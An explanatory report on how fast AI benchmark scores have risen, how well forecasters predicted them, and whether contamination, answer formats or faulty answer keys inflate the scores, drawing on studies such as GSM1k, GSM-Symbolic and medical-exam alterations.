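Other companies have since used their own harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes one, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company ran this test itself. If the claim holds up, ARC-AGI-3 scores in mid-2026 depended heavily on how well the software around a model preserved its memory.

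ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation acknowledges that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

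## How fast was the climb, and did forecasters see it coming?

On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the best models took up to four years to rise from their first scores to human expert level. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best scores rose from 6% to 97.6% in 14 months. In 2021, professional forecasters badly underestimated how quickly scores would rise. A different group came much closer when forecasting scores for 2025, but their task was probably easier.

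### From release to saturation

The table shows how long each of five tests took to saturate, meaning that the best reported score passed 90%. This rule is crude but easy to apply. Several of the times are upper limits, because an earlier model may have passed 90% sooner.

| Test | Released | Human level | Time to human level | Time to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8%, an estimate for experts | 4 years at most | 4 years at most |
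| MATH | Early 2021 | 90%, the best of six students | 3½ years at most | 3½ years at most |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | Specialists recruited by OpenAI | About 10 months | Under 3 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | At least two people solved each puzzle | Over 8 months | Over 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | No score available | – | 14 months at most |

The ARC-AGI-2 row stops in late 2025, when the best system scored 54%, so it is almost certainly out of date.

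How long models took to reach human level depends heavily on which human you pick. On MATH, Minerva (with voting) beat the student who disliked mathematics about 15 months after the benchmark's release. The six students averaged 72%, and the best model was still just short of that in mid-2023. Models reached the olympiad gold medallist's 90% in 2024 or a little earlier. On MMLU, GPT-4 came within 3.4 points of the expert estimate two and a half years after that benchmark's release, and closing the gap may have taken another year and a half.

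According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The newest test in the table lasted much less time than the oldest, but that doesn't prove progress sped up. A test won't last long if it starts only slightly beyond the best models. It also won't last long if its questions are all about equally hard, because once models can solve some of them, they can soon solve most. MMLU's questions vary widely in difficulty, so models worked through it gradually.

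### Why percentages mislead near the ceiling

The best MMLU score rose by more than 40 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but by less than 3 from GPT-4o to o1. Some of that slowdown comes from the percentage scale, because a model that scores 88% has only 12 points left to gain.

Statisticians often convert such scores to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of questions answered correctly. The fraction inside the brackets is the number of right answers for every wrong one.

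| Score | Right answers per wrong answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 19.0 | 2.9 |

On this scale, the step from 50% to 73% is about as large as the step from 88% to 95%, although the first is 23 percentage points and the second is 7. Each step multiplies the number of right answers per wrong answer by about 2.6 or 2.7.

Progress on MMLU slowed even when measured in log-odds. From GPT-4o to o1, the gain was 0.3 on MMLU and 2.5 on MATH, so the gains were uneven on this scale too.

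The log-odds scale also has problems near 100%. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect candidate will score only about 95%, so log-odds will understate how good that candidate is. Scores on small tests are also very noisy in that range. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4, which is 3.7 in log-odds. One more mistake would have lowered that to 3.0, a drop as large as going from 67% to 50%.

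### How many tests have saturated?

Researchers define saturation differently, so their counts measure different things. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, treated a test as saturated once any model had scored 80%. They looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models, and 27 were saturated by this definition. Fifteen of the other 25 were from 2025 and eight were from 2024. The remaining two, both tests of video understanding, were from before 2023.

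Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, instead asked whether a test can still tell the best models apart. By their definition, a test is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the test's apparent ceiling. They studied 60 text-only benchmarks and calculated an index from the best five scores on each:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, index = exp(−R²).

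Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. The index is 1 if all five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap becomes too large to attribute to chance. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks the index was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high or very high saturation.

 

The count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues accounted for the number of questions in each test. They treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the top five models score between 89% and 92% on a test of 1,000 questions. The index is 0.85 (high saturation) with √n, but 0.005 (very low saturation) with all 1,000 questions. When Akhtar and colleagues tried both settings, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed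 in the same category.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models tied at 30% would produce a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

The comparisons between benchmarks are more useful than the total. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

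### Joining tests on one scale

Because single tests wear out, measuring progress over several years means combining them. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from human testing, offers a way to do this. It estimates the ability of the takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

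score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope specific to the benchmark. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The log-odds of the expected score are α(C − D), so each extra unit of capability adds α to them.

The slope shows how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a wider spread of difficulty lets a test cover a wider range of models but makes it measure each of them less precisely. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences between models near that level and nearly useless elsewhere.

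To see how the joining works, suppose there is an easy test and a hard test, both with a slope of 1.

- Model A takes both tests. It scores 88% on the easy one (log-odds of 2) and 27% on the hard one (−1), so the hard test is 3 units harder.
- Model B takes only the hard test and scores 73% (+1), which puts it 2 units above A.
- Model C takes only the easy test and scores 50% (0), which puts it 2 units below A.

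B is therefore 4 units above C, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that B would score about 98% on the easy test.

Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program adjusted every C, D and α until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes two points on the scale. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), these are Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

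Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't describe everything a model can do, and say they chose a single number for simplicity. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Even so, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It is less reliable for new benchmarks, whose difficulty it probably overestimates while nearly every model scores close to zero.

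The ranking of models doesn't depend much on Epoch's own data. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler version of the ECI, in which every test has the same slope, to a separate collection of results. Its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with the ECI's. This is better evidence for the order of the models than for the distances between them, which depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

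Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also from Epoch, describes this as a 90% acceleration. The earlier rate is based on scores going back to December 2021, and Epoch warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

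April 2024 is an odd date for the change, because OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning models until that September. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (April 2026) suggests an explanation. It compared several growth curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures of progress showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: the ECI, the length of task that models can complete, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across those three, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

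Epoch AI updated the two ECI lines with data from 1 September 2026. The line for reasoning models, drawn through 13 record-setting models, rises by 14 points a year, and the line for non-reasoning models, drawn through 10, rises by 6. In mid-September 2024 the lines are between 4 and 5 points apart, which is roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. A single line with one bend can't jump, so the bend probably has to come early to make up the difference, which would explain why it falls in April.

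The highest score in that dataset is 162.5, for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists its score as 167. The trend line predicted about 165 for the week of its release, so Astra scored slightly above trend but well within the expected range.

Some of the acceleration may reflect which tests are in the index. Two of its five groups of benchmarks are coding and mathematics, the subjects where reinforcement learning works best. An index with more essay-writing might show a smaller change.

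### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted what the best scores on several benchmarks would be at the end of June 2022. They expected about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU. The actual best scores were 50.3% and about 68%. The blog Planned Obsolescence reports that the forecasters had thought even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than they did.

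The forecast for MATH was too low partly because of timing. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the exact date the forecasts were for. The previous best was about 7%, so the same forecast for one day earlier would have been too high. The forecasters were still too confident, because a forecast that allowed for sudden jumps would have given 50% a reasonable chance. They also underestimated progress on a video benchmark, but overestimated it on a test with images altered to fool the model.

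Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, for the following summer. He gave a probability for each of a range of possible scores. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so he was slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. Most of the sources of improvement he had listed as reasons also turned up, which makes his accuracy less likely to be luck. His main oversight was not expecting developers to train larger models on more data as well.

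A larger exercise took place the same year. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts in a relevant field and some of them superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened:

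| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes weren't independent, since better language models raise all four chances at once. It is fair to say that both groups made one large mistake, about how fast language models would improve, and that the experts' mistake was smaller. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

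Superforecasters and experts both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. So neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

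### Benchmarks compared with other measures

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. The forecasts showed no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error.

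The analyst who wrote the study doubts that AI advances quickly on tests and slowly everywhere else, because some of the non-test measures had little to do with AI. The computing questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 had much time to affect anything.

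By contrast, forecasts of AI revenue for 2025 were too low. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of that year. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

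Their benchmark forecasts were mostly good. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which human experts score 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The other four tests use percentages, so it is possible to compare them with the forecasts from 2021:

| Test | Median or group forecast | Result | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +38 | +1.9 |
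| MMLU, 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | +11 | +0.5 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | +1 | 0.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer), 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | +13 | +0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), 2025 | 62% | 82% | +20 | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | −7 | −0.5 |

A plus sign means models did better than forecast. In log-odds, the 7-point error on SWE-bench Verified is about as large as the 13-point error on OSWorld. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also high, given that all the models Epoch had tested had between them solved only 87% of the problems.

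### Better forecasters or an easier task?

There is some evidence that forecasters learned from earlier results. Steinhardt's second set of forecasts was much better than his first, and experts in the 2022 tournament adjusted to Minerva's result faster than superforecasters did. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had already scored, though they raised it later in the tournament.

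But the good forecasts for 2025 came from different people. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and they tended to expect rapid progress. The Hypermind platform is a better check on whether forecasters learned, because it ran forecasts on the same two tests again in 2022. Its forecasters predicted MATH well the second time, but the MMLU result was again far above their expected range.

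Forecasting had also become easier. In 2021 forecasters had MATH results for only a couple of models, all close to zero, and scores like that make it very hard to tell when a rise will begin. By the 2025 survey, the best scores on the four percentage tests ranged from about 24% to 72%, counting OpenAI's newly announced o3, and recent scores in that range are a much better guide to the next ones. They weren't enough for accurate forecasts on Cybench, where some forecasters ignored the existing trend and others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

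It helped even more that 2025 brought no change as large as the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The ECI rose along a nearly straight line all year. Extending the older, non-reasoning line to August 2025 gives an ECI of about 138, whereas GPT-5, released that month, scored 150. A forecast based on the old trend would therefore have been about 12 points too low, or about ten months of progress at the new rate and almost two years at the old one.

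The tournament's olympiad question did span that change, because forecasters answered it in 2022, two years before the first reasoning models, and models won gold in July 2025. Both groups had given that outcome the lowest probability of the four AI outcomes. The longer wait may also have made it harder to forecast, although Open Philanthropy found no sign that Metaculus forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, up to about two years. Forecasts had therefore probably improved by 2025 mostly because trends were steadier and data were better, and less because forecasters had learned to expect fast progress.

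## Could the scores come from memorised answers or from the format of the questions?

A model can score well without being good at the subject if it read the answers during training or picks up hints from the way the questions are written. Both happen, but they explain only a small part of the climb. When researchers have given the best models new questions of the same kind, the models have mostly scored close to their earlier results. Smaller models' scores drop more, and some models' scores drop a lot when the answer options on a medical exam change.

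### How test questions get into training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is often accidental. Someone puts a test online, others copy its questions into papers, forums and revision sites, and a developer then trains a model on much of the web. OpenAI found that it had accidentally mixed parts of BIG-bench, a collection of tasks for language models, into GPT-4's training data, so it left that benchmark out of its results.

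Developers also deliberately train models on material similar to the test questions. Many benchmarks have a training set, which developers may train on, and a separate test set used for scoring. GSM8K, for example, has about 8,500 primary-school arithmetic word problems split between the two. OpenAI added problems from the training sets of GSM8K and another benchmark, MATH, to GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematics. It therefore recommended treating GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K as something between a result on an unfamiliar test and a result after training for that test.

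Researchers have three main ways to check whether contamination has raised a score. They can search the training data for the questions, write new questions that match the old ones, or use an exam that came out after training ended. Usually only the developer can search the training data. Researchers who use a later exam have to trust the developer's stated cutoff date, which can be approximate. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, but OpenAI says a small amount was more recent.

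### OpenAI's search for copied text

OpenAI checked GPT-4's exams as follows:

1. It removed spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data, leaving only letters and numbers.
2. It picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question, or took the whole question if it was shorter.
3. It flagged the question if any of those strings appeared in the training data.
4. It worked out the exam score again without the flagged questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

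Fifty characters is roughly ten English words, so the search finds copies but misses paraphrases. It can also miss partial copies. Suppose a revision site copies half of a question word for word and rewords the rest. Each of the three random strings has less than a 50% chance of falling entirely within the copied half, so all three will miss it at least one time in eight.

The search can also flag questions whose answers GPT-4 never saw, because OpenAI compared only the questions, sometimes without their answer options. It flagged 82% of the multiple-choice questions in AP English Literature, probably because they quote published books that are online. OpenAI didn't search the much smaller dataset it used for later training, which it thought was unlikely to contain any particular question.

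If GPT-4 had memorised the answers, it should have done better on the flagged questions. On some exams it did much worse:

| Multiple-choice section | Questions | Flagged | Score on flagged questions | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 100 | 39% | 64.1% | 83.6% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 35% | 71.4% | 88.5% |
| Self-assessment for doctors | 1,080 | 19% | 73.0% | 75.1% |
| AP World History | 55 | 27% | 100% | 92.5% |
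| AP English Literature | 55 | 82% | 75.6% | 60.0% |

Without the flagged questions, GPT-4's LSAT score would have been 169 instead of 163. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall, because removing flagged questions generally changed scores only slightly and raised them about as often as it lowered them.

That conclusion is fair for word-for-word copies but weaker for paraphrases, because a question GPT-4 had read in other words would count as clean and raise the clean group's score. The flagged LSAT questions also seem to have been harder than the rest, and a gap of almost 20 points could easily hide a small benefit from memory.

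### A new test to match an old one

Researchers who can't see the training data can check for memorised answers by writing a new test that closely matches an old one and comparing the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Scale AI wrote such a test, GSM1k, to match GSM8K. Annotators each saw three GSM8K problems of the intended difficulty, then wrote new ones without help from any language model, producing 2,108 in total. Other annotators solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. After further review, and after removing some problems so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, the team had 1,205 problems left.

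A drop in scores means little if the new test is harder, so Zhang and colleagues tested this in three ways:

- They showed annotators four old problems and one new one, and paid them for spotting the new one. The annotators were right 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones.
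- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

GSM1k was about as hard as GSM8K, possibly a little easier, but the worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on it. Models in the Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models lost little or nothing, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. The models that lost points could still solve problems they hadn't memorised. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

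Memorisation seems to be one cause of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the relationship was loose. One of the models with the largest drops assigned that text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models' scores barely dropped, even though their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also fit a model to a test indirectly, by collecting similar problems or by choosing the version of the model that scores best on the test.

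The best models' scores may have held steady because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models were good enough that seeing the problems made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data carefully for only its largest model. This makes sense, since a model that can already solve nearly every problem has little to gain from remembering some of the answers.

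The evidence is weaker for medicine. Models score lower on MedBullets than on the older and better-known MedQA, but no one has shown that the two are equally hard, so the gap may have nothing to do with memorisation.

### The same problems with different details

A cheaper method is to keep the old problems and change their details. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers a program could replace. They made 50 versions of each problem, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage correct for six of the models:

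| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered Gemma2-9b-it's score by about 8 points and GPT-4o's by almost nothing, which is close to the pattern on GSM1k. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that current models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

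The new names and numbers give only weak evidence for this. Each model's original score comes from a single version of 100 problems, so a score of 87% has a standard error of about 3 points. The original scores were on the high side for 21 of the 25 models, which looks like more than chance, but all the models took the same 100 problems. If those versions happened to be slightly easy, nearly every model would appear to drop. The new versions also had slightly larger answers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues found that models could do arithmetic of that size almost perfectly. Other researchers objected to their significance test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops aren't statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

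The irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and a small Llama model subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. First showing models eight solved versions of the problem without the remark mostly didn't help.

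Making more mistakes when a problem contains a distraction is a real weakness, but it has little to do with contamination, because the distraction makes the problem harder. It is also arguable whether some of the distractions are irrelevant. One question asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a person could reasonably wonder whether the donated ones count. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect changed names to affect a pupil with a real understanding of mathematics, but they don't report testing any pupils.

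The dispute over letter-string analogies involved tests of both people and models. In a typical problem, the test-taker has to work out what "i j k l" should become if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e". GPT-3 had beaten undergraduates on these problems in the UCLA group's study. Critics then rearranged the alphabet so that a model couldn't rely on having seen the usual order. GPT-3 failed even on simple versions, while people did well on all of them. The UCLA group replied that the altered problems also require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were bad at. They showed that GPT-4 could solve the altered problems about as well as people when allowed to write and run code to do the counting.

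The reply shows that a later model could find the rule in an alphabet it had never seen. But the undergraduates didn't need a computer to count letters, so GPT-3's original score overstated how well its ability carried over to new material.

### Do newer models still depend on the wording?

The reasoning models did best in Mirzadeh and colleagues' study. With two extra conditions in each problem, o1-preview still got 94% right, while the small models' scores fell by half. By 2026, the leading models' LSAT scores hardly changed when Ku shuffled the answer options.

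Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They took 100 questions from each of six datasets and put each question to nine openly available models in 24 ways, varying the wording, worked examples, temperature and stray characters. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

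Consistency rose with accuracy, and average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On an easy task, judging whether film reviews were positive, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave the same answer to every wording of 81% to 94% of the questions. Both figures were lower on harder datasets. The models also showed little sign of contamination, because they rarely got the original wording right and the paraphrases wrong.

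Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become reliable on a task as they master it. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that is almost always right must almost always give the same answer. They allow for this by comparing each model with one whose mistakes fall at random, but that standard is easy to beat because real mistakes cluster on hard questions, which a model may get wrong in the same way all 24 times. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in consistency. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model scored within a point of each other on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, yet the larger was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller on 56%. The study left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because of their cost.

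### What multiple choice gives away

A taker who knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If a taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest,

score = k + (1 − k) / 4.

After correcting for guessing, GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers, and o1's 90.8% to knowing about 88%. The correction widens the gap between the two models from 47 points to about 63, because weaker models gain more from guessing.

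The answer options can also hint at the right answer. If the right answer is most often C, a model that favours C will score higher, and shuffling the options removes that advantage. Exam writers sometimes add careful qualifications to the right answer so that no one can dispute it, which can make it the longest option. Students learn to look for this, and a model trained on thousands of exam papers can learn it too.

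Medical exams provide striking evidence that the answer options affect models' scores. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the right option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered the original and altered versions of those 68 questions.

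| Model | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The paper's running text gives the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o in a different order. These figures come from its table, where the columns agree with each other.)

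The scores of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, dropped least. DeepSeek-R1 got only six fewer questions right, and the 95% confidence interval for its drop runs from about 3 to 19 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same, and they take the drops as a sign of pattern matching. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) also notes that models with high scores on medical exams have failed at seemingly trivial reasoning tasks.

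Doctors would probably lose some marks too, although Bedi and colleagues didn't test any, because the altered questions are harder. The originals ask for the best answer, which a candidate can find by comparing the options, but to choose "None of the other answers" a candidate has to be sure that every other option is wrong. That seems hard to judge, since Bedi and colleagues found in screening that "None of the other answers" didn't qualify as the correct choice for 32 of the 100 questions. Only one clinician did the checking, so some of the remaining 68 may be arguable too.

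Still, doctors who got 85% on the originals seem unlikely to fall below 50%, as GPT-4o did. The non-reasoning models probably relied heavily on recognising familiar answers. The experiment can't show whether they had memorised these particular questions or had learned that "none of the above" is rarely right.

### When the answer key is wrong

Memorised answers and helpful answer options raise scores, but errors in the answer key usually lower them. Such errors are common even in easy subjects. When Zhang and colleagues had a second person solve each new primary-school problem, about a third failed the check.

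The audits of well-known benchmarks found a lot of errors:

- **MMLU:** Researchers led by Aryo Gema at the University of Edinburgh rechecked several thousand questions in 2024. They estimated that about 6.5% of the test had errors, including more than half of the virology questions they checked.
- **Humanity's Last Exam:** FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's organisers later put the rate of disputed answers in this area at about 18%.
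- **FrontierMath:** Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4.

Suppose that a test has 100 four-option questions and the key is wrong on six of them. A perfect solver would score 94%, losing a mark on each faulty question. Now take a solver who is right 90% of the time and whose wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options. That solver's expected score is

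0.94 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.10 × ⅓ ≈ 0.848,

or about 85%. The small second term comes from mistakes that happen to match a mistake in the key.

On this test, a model that scores 97% must have agreed with the key on at least three questions where the key is wrong. It may have memorised the answers or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote them. Either way, the points above 94% wouldn't show greater ability. The true ceiling on MMLU is less clear, because some of its errors are ambiguous questions, where a good solver will sometimes match the key.

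Choosing questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a good model will fail every question whose key is wrong. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong keys, and current models solve 70% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, the organisers keep about 28 or 29 sound questions and all five faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 15%. This may partly explain why Humanity's Last Exam has so many disputed answers and why the best scores on it are still far from 100%.

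### How much of the climb is left?

Contamination could account for several points of a small model's score on a popular public test, but it can't account for most of the rise in the best models' scores. Even if it had added 8 points to o1's score on MMLU, as much as the largest drop on GSM1k, that would be about a sixth of the improvement since GPT-3. Contamination matters more when comparing the best models with each other, because a two-point lead on MedQA, whose questions have been public for years, could come entirely from memorised answers.

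Scores on exams released after a model's training data ended are the best evidence that its ability is real. The leading models scored above 90% on one such LSAT. The 2026 olympiad and University of Tokyo papers were also new when models took them. The olympiad and Tokyo's mathematics paper required written solutions, so neither remembered answers nor multiple-choice tricks can explain the results on those two.

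The question format probably explains part of the high medical scores of non-reasoning models up to early 2025. Reasoning models depended on the format less, but there is no equally careful test of models from late 2026.

Models may also score well because the kinds of question are familiar, and this is much harder to rule out. A new LSAT resembles dozens of old ones, and a model may have read most of them along with their explanations. Human candidates practise on past papers because the tests are similar, though no one has time to read as many.

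## Does a high score mean the same thing in a model as in a person?

A high score means only partly the same thing in a model as in a person. In both, it shows an ability to answer questions of that kind. A person with a high score can probably also do many things the exam never tested, because different abilities tend to go together in people. They go together in models too, at least on written tests, but the pattern is different, and models can lack abilities that every human candidate has.

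### What an exam board infers from a score

Spanish doctors who want to train as specialists sit a national multiple-choice exam, the MIR. According to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, 13,711 people took it in January 2025, competing for 9,007 training places, and it counted for 90% of the grade that ranked them. Its 200 questions are meant to show how a candidate would do on the thousands of others the examiners could have set, and how good a doctor the candidate will be.

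García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, break this reasoning into four steps, following the testing theorist Michael Kane:

1. **Scoring:** the mark correctly records what the candidate answered.
2. **Generalisation:** the candidate would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
3. **Extrapolation:** the candidate will also do well at things outside the exam, such as treating patients.
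4. **Decision:** the score is a good enough reason to offer the candidate a place.

Exam boards have evidence for the second step. *The MIR 2018 Exam* analysed the answers of 3,868 physicians and found a reliability of 0.944 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so candidates who did well on some questions generally did well on the rest.

The third step depends on how abilities are related in people. Across a wide range of mental tests, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, so someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one test will, on average, score about one standard deviation above average on another. This link is fairly loose, but an exam board can also rely on what candidates have in common. Medical candidates have spent years in lecture rooms and on wards, and all of them can remember a patient they met yesterday, so an exam can safely leave out what every candidate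 can do.

None of this evidence is about language models.

### One test, two kinds of taker

To compare a model's ability with a person's, a tester needs measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a formal definition:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w).

Here x is the test result, w is the trait the tester wants to measure, v is the test-taker's group, and F is the distribution of results. If two test-takers have the same ability, knowing their groups should not help you predict their results.

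Human tests can fail this condition too. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a maths test taken by native English speakers and people still learning English. If a question is harder for the learners than for native speakers who are equally good at maths, testers call this differential item functioning and may remove the question.

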